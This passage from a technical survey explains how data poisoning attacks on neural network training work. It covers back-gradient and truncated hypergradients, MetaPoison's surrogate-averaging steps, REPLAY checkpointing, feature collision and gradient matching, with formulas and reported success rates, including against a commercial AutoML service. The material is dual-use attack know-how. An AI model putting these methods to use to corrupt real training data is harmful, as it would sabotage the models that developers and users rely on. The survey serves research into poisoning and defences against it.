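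In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) trained the model for a limited number of steps, then retraced those steps while accumulating the hypergradient. They used plain gradient descent, which they list among the procedures an attacker can retrace exactly. But their algorithm steps back using the gradient at the later point, because the earlier point is still unknown. In the three-point regression with $y = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, three training steps take the slope from 0 to 0.936, but three retraced steps take it back to 0.74 instead of 0. This mismatch is harmless in the regression, where $H$ and $M$ are the same everywhere, but in a neural network they change along the path.

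The attack worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues added up to 20 poisons to 100 training examples for spam and ransomware detection, and unrolled 80 to 200 steps. When poisons made up 15% of the spam training set, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images and 60 unrolled steps, the error of a logistic regression almost doubled when poisons made up less than 6% of the training set. In a variant that aimed to have 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% poisons raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

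Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a deeper network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons raised its error only slightly, and not significantly. The same number raised the error of a logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. They suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, but called the experiment a proof of concept and asked for a more systematic study. The search may also have been too weak, since they optimised the poisons one at a time in two passes, and they tested only one small budget.

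Some attacks on smaller learners still differentiate backwards through training. For example, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) retrains a regression model after every change to the poisons and computes the hypergradient by differentiating backwards through that training.

### What truncation leaves out

A cheaper option is to go back only $K$ steps. In the three-point regression with $\eta = 0.1$, each training step multiplies the previous derivative by $1 - 0.1\times 6 = 0.4$ and adds 0.1. Starting from $w = 0$ with $y = 1$:

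| Steps | Slope $w$ | $dw/dy$ | Shortfall from the exact derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.156 | 6.4% |
| Full training | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

The derivatives are the partial sums of the Neumann series for $1/6$. Shaban and colleagues proved more generally that, near an optimum, differentiating through only the last $K$ steps amounts to keeping the first $K$ terms of the Neumann series.

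An attacker can train the model fully and differentiate through only the last $K$ steps, or run only $K$ steps from some starting point and differentiate through those. Both methods give the same $dw/dy$ in the regression, but the hypergradient, $w\,dw/dy$, also depends on the final slope $w$. With $K = 1$, the hypergradient is 0.1 after full training and 0.06 after a single step from zero, while the exact value is 0.167.

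For full training followed by truncation, Shaban and colleagues bounded the error. If the training loss curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction and the step size is small enough, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{(1-\eta\alpha)^K}{\eta\alpha}.$$

The error therefore shrinks exponentially with $K$, but the rate depends on the flattest direction. In the regression, $\eta\alpha$ is 0.6, so three steps are nearly enough. If $\eta\alpha$ were 0.001, halving the bound would take about 700 steps.

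A few steps can be enough for a linear model. Shaban and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 MNIST images, half of them with corrupted labels, and used the hypergradient to learn how much weight to give each image. Differentiating through all 100 training steps gave 88.33% test accuracy. Five steps gave 88.05% in about half the time, and one step gave 87.50%. However, this experiment repaired the effects of bad data rather than poisoning a model, and its loss was strongly convex. In another experiment, on a neural network, the hypergradient's truncation error shrank exponentially with the number of steps only when the training loss included a penalty that kept the parameters close to a reference point.

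### How a short horizon can mislead

When a model has both steep and flat directions, truncation can give the derivative the wrong sign, and no change of step size would correct this.

Suppose a model has two parameters that do not interact. The training loss has curvature 6 in the first and 0.06 in the second, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. The attacker controls one number in the data, and raising it by one unit pushes the first parameter up by 0.3 per step and the second by 0.1, before the loss pulls them back. The attacker wants the first parameter to rise and the second to fall, so it minimizes $F = w_2 - w_1$. After three steps the edit has raised the first parameter by 0.47 and the second by 0.30, so it appears to help. After full training it has raised them by 0.5 and 16.7. The edit backfires because the flat parameter keeps rising for hundreds of steps after the steep one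 has settled.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) documented a bias of this kind in the choice of learning rates. A small learning rate quickly damps the noise in steep directions, so it looks best over a short horizon, but it slows progress in flat directions. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the search chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. The experiments did not involve poisons, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it weakens an attack.

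Longer horizons do not always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short horizons with full ones in training runs of 200 to 1,000 steps. The full horizon clearly improved results on small tabular datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The paper suggests that both searches got stuck in similar local optima on the harder problem. Maclaurin and colleagues also found that training becomes chaotic at high learning rates, so a derivative taken through many steps is a poor guide to the effect of any change large enough to be useful.

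### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, cut the look-ahead to two steps and spent the computation on many surrogates instead. Their main attack was targeted and clean-label. By imperceptibly altering training images of dogs, for instance, it aimed to make a network classify one particular test image of a bird as a dog. The search runs as follows:

1. Train 24 surrogates from different random starting parameters and stop each at a different epoch (a pass through the training data), so that they range from untrained to well advanced.
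2. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two SGD steps on data that include the current poisons.
3. Compute each copy's loss on the bird image with the label "dog", and average the 24 losses.
4. Differentiate the average through the two steps, adjust the poisons' pixels, and project them back into the budget.
5. Train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data, and restart any that has reached the last epoch from new random parameters.
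6. Return to step 2, for 60 rounds in all.

If $\Phi_2(w, z)$ denotes the parameters after two training steps from $w$ on the edited data, each round takes a gradient step on

$$\min_{z\in Z}\;\frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24} F\big(\Phi_2(w_m, z)\big).$$

The staggered surrogates compensate for the short horizon by forcing each poison to help at whatever stage of training it appears, so its small effects can accumulate over a full run. In one test reported in the appendices to *MetaPoison*, the average loss after two steps fell from about 9 to about 4, but misclassification required a loss below zero. The poisons never achieved their goal within the search horizon, but they did in victims trained from scratch. The two-step loss also stopped falling after about 25 rounds, while the success rate on new victims kept rising until round 200, so an attacker cannot judge the poisons by the loss that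 the search minimises.

Huang and colleagues justified the two-step horizon partly by citing Shaban and colleagues' exponential bound. That bound covers the last steps of a run that ends near a minimum around which the loss is strongly convex, but the surrogates are neural networks in the middle of training. Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied the horizon, in which one step produced worse poisons, two to nine steps performed about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. The experiment did not cover the hundreds or thousands of steps over which a flat direction could matter.

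### What the attack achieved

Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, mostly with 500 altered images, which is 1% of the dataset but 10% of the poisoned class. Their standard budget let them change each colour value in a poison by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and also recolour the image slightly. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten target images and trained six victim models from scratch on each set of poisons. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim gave the target the attacker's chosen label.

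At a poison budget of 1%, the success rate was 40–90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. It fell sharply between 1% and 0.1%, though some attacks still worked with five poisons, and occasionally with one. Overall accuracy barely changed except at a budget of 10%. An older method, which makes poisons resemble the target in a pretrained network's internal features, never succeeded against victims trained from scratch.

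These figures contradict the weak result of 2017 less directly than they might seem to, because the attacks had different goals. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to raise the network's overall error, while MetaPoison had to change one answer. When Huang and colleagues gave MetaPoison the indiscriminate goal, error rose by only a few percentage points, which they suggest is because an objective covering many images places too many demands on the same poisons. MetaPoison showed that deep networks trained from scratch are vulnerable to targeted attacks, but left open how much a small poisoning budget can lower their overall accuracy.

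### Why a poison can fail on the next run

Some of a poison's effect depends on properties that most training runs share, and some depends on details specific to one run, such as its starting parameters and batch order. A search on a single surrogate model exploits both, but only the effect that depends on shared properties transfers to the victim's model.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the best direction for the edit in run $r$ is $s + e_r$, where $s$ is a shared part of length 1 and $e_r$ is an accidental part of length 3, at right angles to $s$ and to the accidental part of every other run. An edit $z$ of length 1 has the effect $z\cdot(s + e_r)$. Tuned to one surrogate, the edit has an effect of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ on that surrogate but only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ on a new run. Averaging over $R$ surrogates shrinks the accidental part, and the effect on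 a new run becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/R}}.$$

With 24 surrogates this is 0.85, and with 48 it is 0.92. Most of the benefit comes early.

In experiments, poisons computed on one surrogate were ineffective, and the success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting surrogates from new random parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60% over 100 victim runs. When the victim instead fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker also had, the attacker knew the starting parameters, and about 25 poisons among 50,000 images succeeded every time.

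Averaging makes a poison more reliable but doesn't guarantee success. In one test, the researchers used different random seeds to compute six sets of 500 poisons for the same target, then trained 300 victims on each set. The distribution of outcomes was almost identical across the sets, and about half the victims in each misclassified the target, so the remaining uncertainty came from the victims' training, not from the search. Random samples of 500 from a larger set of 5,000 poisons worked even better than 500 computed directly, so the attack does not depend on the victim collecting every poison.

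### Different settings and architectures

The surrogate and the victim can also differ in their training settings and architecture. The success rate was 95% at a 1% budget when both were six-layer convolutional networks. It stayed at 83% or above when the victim used a different learning rate or batch size, but fell to 76% when the victim used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Augmentation is standard for image classifiers but was off in the main experiments, so the main results somewhat overstate the threat to a typical victim.

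The next table shows success rates between architectures, also at 1%. ResNet20 and VGG13 are two standard image networks.

| Surrogate | Victim: six-layer network | Victim: ResNet20 | Victim: VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Against a VGG13 victim, poisons computed on ResNet20 succeeded far more often than poisons computed on VGG13 itself. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and may stop the search from overfitting. So when an attack does poorly with a surrogate identical to the victim, a different surrogate might still produce a stronger attack.

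Larger mismatches can make an attack fail. In the 2017 experiments, poisons computed on one linear classifier transferred well to other linear classifiers but less well to the small neural network, and poisons computed on that network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. On MNIST, poisons computed on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

The strongest test of the gap between the attacker's simulated training and the victim's real training used the 2020 version of Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service. Google did not disclose the service's architecture or training procedure. Huang and colleagues computed poisons on ResNet20 and uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisons included. They trained 20 models for each poison budget, two for each target bird. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, with little effect on overall accuracy.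 This shows that poisons can work on a system the attacker knows almost nothing about, but 20 models are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

### What averaging costs

The computation grows in proportion to the number of surrogates. Huang and colleagues reported that searching for 500 poisons takes about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), whose *Witches' Brew* replaces unrolling with gradient matching, estimated that this search takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Each victim trained for 200 epochs, so one search took about as much computation as training 45 victims.

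That much computation was feasible for CIFAR-10, but Geiping and colleagues considered it too demanding for ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Each look-ahead covered two of the roughly 80,000 SGD steps in a victim's 200 epochs of training, and longer look-aheads would require more computation.

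## Can the attacker differentiate through a whole training run?

An attacker can differentiate through a whole training run if the network is small. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed hypergradients, which they call metagradients, through complete training runs. They used these to craft poisons that made up 2.5% of an image classifier's training set and lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. This had been difficult because the backward pass needs more training states than most computers can store, and because the exact derivative of ordinary training is often infinite or a poor predictor of what a change in the data will do.

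### Recomputing the training states

A training state consists of everything the next step depends on, which is the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps two averages for every parameter, so a network with 100 million parameters has a state of 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving every state of a 100,000-step run would take 120 terabytes.

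Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, applies checkpointing at several levels. It divides the run into $k$ segments, divides each segment into $k$ shorter ones, and continues down to single steps. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $k = 10$, it works like this:

1. Train for 1,000 steps, saving the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Load the state at step 900 and retrain from there, saving every tenth state up to 990.
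3. Load the state at step 990 and retrain from there, saving every state up to 999.
4. Differentiate through the last ten steps in reverse order, then delete their states.
5. Load the state at step 980, recompute the nine states after it and differentiate through those ten steps. Continue in this way back to step 900.
6. Load the state at step 800 and treat the hundred steps after it in the same way, and so on back to the start.

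The algorithm never holds more than about 30 states, ten for each level of the division. It does about as much computation as four training runs. The first is the original run, two more recompute the states at the finer levels, and the fourth repeats each step to differentiate it. In general, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and takes $1 + \log_k T$ runs. This count slightly understates the computation, because differentiating a step takes more computation than performing it.

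The choice of $k$ trades storage against computation. For 1,000 steps the formulas give:

| $k$ | States stored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

The number of stored states and the number of runs both grow slowly with the length of training. At $k = 10$, differentiating through 100,000 steps takes about 50 states and six runs, so the network with 100 million parameters would need 60 gigabytes of storage instead of 120 terabytes.

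A recomputed state has to match the original, so the attacker must fix the order of the batches and every random choice in training. REPLAY only runs training forwards, so unlike the method of Maclaurin and colleagues, it doesn't need a reversible update rule.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, includes an independent implementation of REPLAY's scheme. It also adds a second scheme, whose storage grows with $\sqrt T$ instead of $\log T$ but whose computation grows only in proportion to $T$.

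### Why an exact derivative can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to a standard training routine, it computed the hypergradients correctly, but they were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation.

One cause is repeated multiplication. The factor $I - \eta H_t$ in the backward pass enlarges the running derivative wherever the loss curves downwards, as it can in a neural network. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of $-0.05$, the factor is 1.005. The derivative grows by only about 5% over ten steps, but over 18,000 steps it grows by a factor of more than $10^{38}$, which is about the largest number that standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

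Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, observed growth at almost exactly this rate. They trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then differentiated its loss on held-out arithmetic problems through all 30,518 training steps. The running derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text were not finite.

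A finite derivative can still mislead. Suppose a model has one parameter, the attacker controls one number $z$ in the data and wants the parameter to be as low as possible, and training returns

$$w(z) = -z + 0.01\sin(1000z).$$

Raising $z$ by 0.1 always lowers $w$, by between 0.08 and 0.12. But the exact derivative is $-1 + 10\cos(1000z)$, which swings between $-11$ and $9$. It is positive at 47% of starting points, where a gradient search would begin in the wrong direction by lowering $z$. Doubling the frequency of the sine wave would almost double the swings in the derivative without making the ripple in $w$ any taller.

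Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that both problems occur in practice. They repeated the 86-million-parameter run with a cap on the size of the running derivative, which made every score finite. To test the scores, they removed random sets of training text, retrained the model each time, and compared the predicted order of the effects with the actual order. The rank correlations for the two runs they tested were 0.22 and 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With 12 retrained models per run, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

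### Metasmoothness

The remedy is to change the training procedure until its derivative becomes informative. Engstrom and colleagues call a procedure metasmooth if small changes to the data cause only small changes to the hypergradient. For a score $f(z) = F(w(z))$, the usual mathematical condition is

$$\|\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(z')\| \le \beta\,\|z - z'\|$$

for any two edits $z$ and $z'$, with a constant $\beta$ that is not too large. Nobody can check this for every pair of edits to a dataset with millions of pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs three training runs and no hypergradient.

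The tester picks a direction $v$ in which to change the data and a step length $h$. Training on the edits $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$ gives three sets of parameters, $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. For each parameter $i$, the test asks whether the second change to the data moved it the same way as the first. The score is a weighted average of the answers:

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,\operatorname{sign}(w_{1,i} - w_{0,i})\,\operatorname{sign}(w_{2,i} - w_{1,i})}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = |w_{2,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

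Because of the weights $d_i$, parameters that barely moved have little effect on the score. A score of 1 means that every parameter with nonzero weight kept moving in its original direction, and $-1$ means that they all reversed direction. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at 0. The first moves to 1 and then 2, the second to 0.5 and then 1.2, and the third to 1 and then back to 0.8. The weights are 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the score is $(2 + 1.2 - 0.8)/4 = 0.6$.

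The score depends on the step length $h$. For the rippled function above, a step of 0.1 gives a perfect score wherever the test starts, because the ripples are too small to reverse the trend over that distance. A step of 0.001 gives a score of $-1$ at about a third of starting points. A good score at one step length therefore doesn't rule out finer ripples that would spoil the exact derivative.

Engstrom and colleagues used the test to compare ways of training a small image network. Four changes made training smoother:

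- Normalisation before the nonlinearity. Image networks usually rescale their internal signals and pass them through a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a kink there. Rescaling the signals before they reach the kink works better than rescaling them afterwards.
- Wider layers, with more units in each.
- Scaled-down outputs. The network multiplies its final scores by a number below 1 before computing the loss.
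- Average pooling. To shrink an image, many networks keep only the largest value in each small patch, so a slight change can switch which value counts. Taking the average removes these switches.

Smoother configurations also let a gradient search raise the loss on held-out images further, which is what a poisoner needs. Smoothing can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the poisoning experiment, the smoothed network reached 92.4% on clean data, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training.

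Stabilising a derivative can harm the model's performance. Lee and colleagues tried stronger damping in the optimiser, which limits how far it moves parameters with small gradients. The language model then solved none of 200 held-out arithmetic problems, whereas the model trained without it had solved 189. Two other changes to training preserved the model's arithmetic skill, but neither produced a usable derivative through the full run.

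### Poisoning CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues used these methods to test how much a small share of poisons can lower a deep network's overall accuracy, a question MetaPoison had left open. They trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker replace 1,000 of them (2.5%). The attacker could change both the pixels and the labels. Each label enters the loss as ten numbers, one per class, so a gradient search can adjust it gradually, as it does a pixel. In total, the attacker had about 3.1 million numbers to choose.

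The search used signed projected ascent:

$$z_{s+1} = P_Z\big(z_s + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_s)\big),$$

where $\hat g_s$ is the hypergradient of the loss on held-out images and $P_Z$ is again projection onto the budget. Taking the sign discards the size of each entry and keeps only its direction, so every pixel value moves by the same amount in a round. A few enormous entries then cannot dominate the update.

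Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. Under the same limits on pixel values, Gradient Canceling, an earlier attack in which the attacker first chooses a corrupted model and then looks for poisons that would produce it, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Bad labels alone would not explain the damage. At a similar budget, label flipping barely affected the CIFAR-10 network in Liao and colleagues' experiments, and even their best search lowered its accuracy by less than four points. The comparison is loose because the models and limits differ. Still, the result is strong evidence against Muñoz-González and colleagues' tentative 2017 suggestion that deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning, and much of the apparent resistance came from weak searches.

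A victim has no reason to train with average pooling and scaled-down outputs, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested the finished poisons on a network with ordinary, non-smooth training. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the smoothed network's drop. The attacker can therefore compute the derivative on a smooth surrogate and still seriously harm a victim whose own derivative would have been useless.

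### What the attacker needed

The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of knowing the clean data and the training procedure. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) observes that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the training procedure, which lets researchers test an attack on the procedure it targets. The transfer test only partly relaxes this assumption, because the victim still trained a similar network on the same images.

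The attacker also had the advantage of controlling the labels, which a clean-label attacker can't do. The budget didn't require a poison to resemble the picture it replaced, so a victim who looked through the training set might notice some of the poisons. MetaPoison worked under much tighter limits on how far a poison could differ from the original picture, though it had the easier goal of changing one answer.

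The search also takes a lot of computation, because each update to the poisons requires a new hypergradient, and each hypergradient takes several training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes REPLAY's computation as comparable to that of training, which is fair for a single hypergradient but not for a search that needs many. At four runs per update and 12 epochs per run, one update takes at least 48 epochs. The 9,000 epochs that Geiping and colleagues estimated for a MetaPoison search would then be enough for fewer than 190 updates. That is practical for a network that trains in minutes, but for a model that takes a month to train, a single update would take about four months on the same hardware.

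As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the poisoning result or a test of the same attack on a much larger model. Anyone who tries either will have to resolve two discrepancies in Engstrom and colleagues' paper. The text lists 12 epochs of training and outputs scaled down by a factor of 10, but the table of settings lists 18 epochs and a factor of 8. These discrepancies don't cast much doubt on the 14-point drop, but the two settings affect how smooth the training is.

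An attacker could use less compute by designing poisons on a small model instead of a large one, provided the poisons transfer. The best evidence on whether they do comes from privacy research. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses REPLAY to design images called canaries, which test whether a model reveals what it was trained on. An auditor adds a random half of the canaries to the training set, then tries to tell from the finished model which canaries were added. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the more the model must be leaking.

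Boglioni and colleagues optimised the canaries on a small network, ResNet-9, with ordinary SGD. The canaries remained effective in larger networks trained with differentially private SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single example can shift the model much. In some settings the audit detected more than twice as much leakage as it did with standard canaries. The advantage held both for networks trained from scratch and for pretrained networks fine-tuned with differential privacy.

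So images optimised through one training run can keep their effect under a different architecture and a different, noisier form of training. But these images were canaries, and a canary only has to change how the model responds to that same canary. Nobody has shown that a poison's effect on how the model responds to other images survives the same changes in architecture and training.

### Longer runs and language models

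Researchers have tested hypergradients more widely than the attack. Most of these tests concern data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. *GUILD*, for example, applies the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses hypergradients to train a generator of synthetic text.

*MAGIC* (2025) turns the hypergradient into a prediction about removing data. If $u_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the training loss, and $f$ is the score of the model trained with those weights, then removing a set $R$ of examples should change the score by about

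$$-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}.$$

A single hypergradient gives a prediction of the effect of removing any set of training examples, and retraining without that set tests the prediction. Like an influence function, the formula is a linear extrapolation, but its derivative is computed through the actual training steps.

The predictions are very accurate for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and compared the predictions with 400 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.98. The best of three methods that use less compute reached 0.39, and an influence function that approximates the Hessian with a refinement of KFAC reached 0.26.

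They also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), training only a small set of added weights. That is about 1,000 steps at their batch size. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biology benchmark by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is one comparison on one model, but it shows that a derivative through training can identify influential data in a model more than a thousand times the size of the usual CIFAR-10 networks, as long as most of the weights stay fixed.

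Training from scratch is harder. After the full-run derivative failed, Lee and colleagues differentiated through short stretches of training that began at saved checkpoints. At 152 million parameters, four stretches of 100 steps gave typical rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. At 86 million, stretches with large batches gave 0.90 to 0.99, but the correlation fell to $-0.08$ when one was extended to 400 steps. The longer stretches also used smaller batches, so the drop could be due to length, noise, or both.

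*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) suggests a likely reason for the gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch. In its tests of related attribution methods, the error depended mainly on the learning rate and on how many steps remained after the model trained on an example. Fine-tuning usually combines a low learning rate with a short run, while an attack on pretraining would have to deal with a high learning rate and a very long run.

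Failure on these tests is a serious warning for a poisoner, but it doesn't quite prove that the search would fail. An attacker only needs to find a direction that helps more often than it hurts, and can recompute it after every update. That doesn't require predicting the effect of removing arbitrary sets of data. The CIFAR-10 attack also used a training procedure that Engstrom and colleagues had smoothed for the purpose, and no one has shown how much the same changes would help when a language model is trained for tens of thousands of steps.

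Even an accurate derivative applies to only one run. Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlations between runs were only $-0.01$ to 0.09. An attacker who used one run to pick the most influential individual blocks would do little better in another run than by picking at random.

Patterns across whole types of text did carry over. For example, worked solutions and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues deleted one type of text at a time, each an eighth of the training blocks, and trained for eight passes over the rest. The model trained without worked solutions solved none of the 200 held-out problems, while a model trained without the same number of random blocks solved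 148. Only worked solutions were written in the test's format, so part of their influence may come from format rather than arithmetic.

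## Can the attacker avoid solving the training problem?

An exact hypergradient takes several training runs, and a search needs many hypergradients. Attacks on large image classifiers therefore often replace the victim's training with something easier to compute. Some optimise the poisons on a fixed model for a property that should steer real training toward the attacker's goal. Others train a model during the search, but never fully. Each relaxation assumes something about the victim's training, and an attack can fail when that assumption is wrong.

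### Feature collision

Most layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that assigns a label based on them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this structure. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. The target $t$ is, say, a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and the base $b$ is an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poison is

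$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so a person would label it "dog". Each step of the search follows the gradient of the first term and then moves the image part of the way back toward $b$. Instead of training a model, the attacker assumes that the victim will use the same features and learn to label the poison correctly.

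Suppose both assumptions hold and the last layer computes the score $a\cdot\phi(x) + c$, with a positive score meaning "dog". The scores of the poison $p$ and the target fish $t$ can differ by at most $\|a\|\,\|\phi(p) - \phi(t)\|$. If training raises the poison's score above that amount, the fish's score must also be positive, so the model labels the fish "dog".

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on the dog and fish classifier that Koh and Liang had attacked, which keeps its features frozen and trains only the last layer. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, each time adding one poison image to the 1,800 training images. The attack succeeded every time, even when no colour value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

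Koh and Liang's influence-function attack had succeeded on 57% of its targets by changing one image. A perfect success rate is unusual, and Shafahi and colleagues explain that this task favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison.

### Surrounding the target with several poisons

The victim may use a different feature extractor, in which the poison and the target no longer have similar features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposes surrounding the target with several poisons in the feature spaces of several surrogates. If a linear classifier gives every poison a positive score, it also gives a positive score to any weighted average of their features, because that score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. The target therefore only has to lie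 in the region between the poisons.

That search has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the region, where a slight change in the features can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, moved the target to the centre by giving all $k$ poisons equal weight:

$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k}\;\sum_m \frac{\big\|\phi_m(t) - \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \phi_m(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_m(t)\|^2},$$

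where $\phi_m$ gives the features in surrogate $m$, and each poison must stay within a pixel budget. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the older search. With frozen features, 4,000 steps took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

The experiments used networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, which the victim fine-tuned on 500 images, usually including five poisons. When the victim fine-tuned every layer, the strongest version of the attack had a success rate 27 percentage points higher than the 2019 method's. In one set of tests, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 58% with ten. Knowledge of the pretraining data also mattered, since success fell to 20–25% when the surrogates and the victim's network had no training images in common.

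Equal weights also make it easy to target an object instead of one photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced $\phi_m(t)$ with the average features of five photographs of the same car from different angles. Against a victim with frozen features, five poisons succeeded on about half of the photographs from other angles, a rate 16 percentage points higher than with a single target photograph.

### What happens when the features change

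Feature collision works well for fine-tuning because the victim starts from features that the attacker can compute or approximate, and often leaves them unchanged. When the victim trains every layer, fitting the poison's label pushes the network toward undoing the collision. The training loss covers the poison, which is labeled as a dog, but not the target, so the network can learn new features that separate the two.

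Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small CIFAR-10 network, even though the victim started from pretrained weights. They altered one frog image so that its features matched an airplane's. After retraining, the poison's features were again close to those of the other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of the other airplanes, and the last layer had barely changed. In the frozen network, by contrast, one poison rotated the last layer's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

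To keep the poisons and the target together, the attack blended a copy of the target into 50 different base images at 30% opacity. It succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. The copies are hard to notice in some images, but this is a much larger edit than making imperceptible changes to one poison.

The attack is harder still when the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's network never contains the features that the attacker used. Geiping and colleagues tested both kinds of feature collision in this setting, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. Against ResNet-18, the original objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and the Bullseye objective 3.75%. Against a six-layer network, with twice the pixel budget, the rates were 52.5% and 78.75%.

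Depth may not be the only factor. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark in which their attack succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. That was 12 percentage points higher than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, however, their attack succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### Gradient matching

An attacker who could choose labels could add the target to the training set with the wrong label. Each training step would then reduce the loss that the attacker cares about. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that their training gradients point in the same direction as the mislabelled target's. Geiping and colleagues built their attack on this idea.

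Let $F(w)$ be the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and let $g_P(w,z)$ be the sum of the poisons' training gradients. The attacker solves

$$\min_{z\in Z}\; 1 - \frac{\nabla F(w)\cdot g_P(w,z)}{\|\nabla F(w)\|\,\|g_P(w,z)\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The parameters $w$ come from a network trained on clean data and stay fixed during the search. The objective doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, because these vary so much during training that no set of poisons could match them throughout. The gradients are taken with respect to the parameters of every layer, so the attack doesn't require the victim to keep any features frozen.

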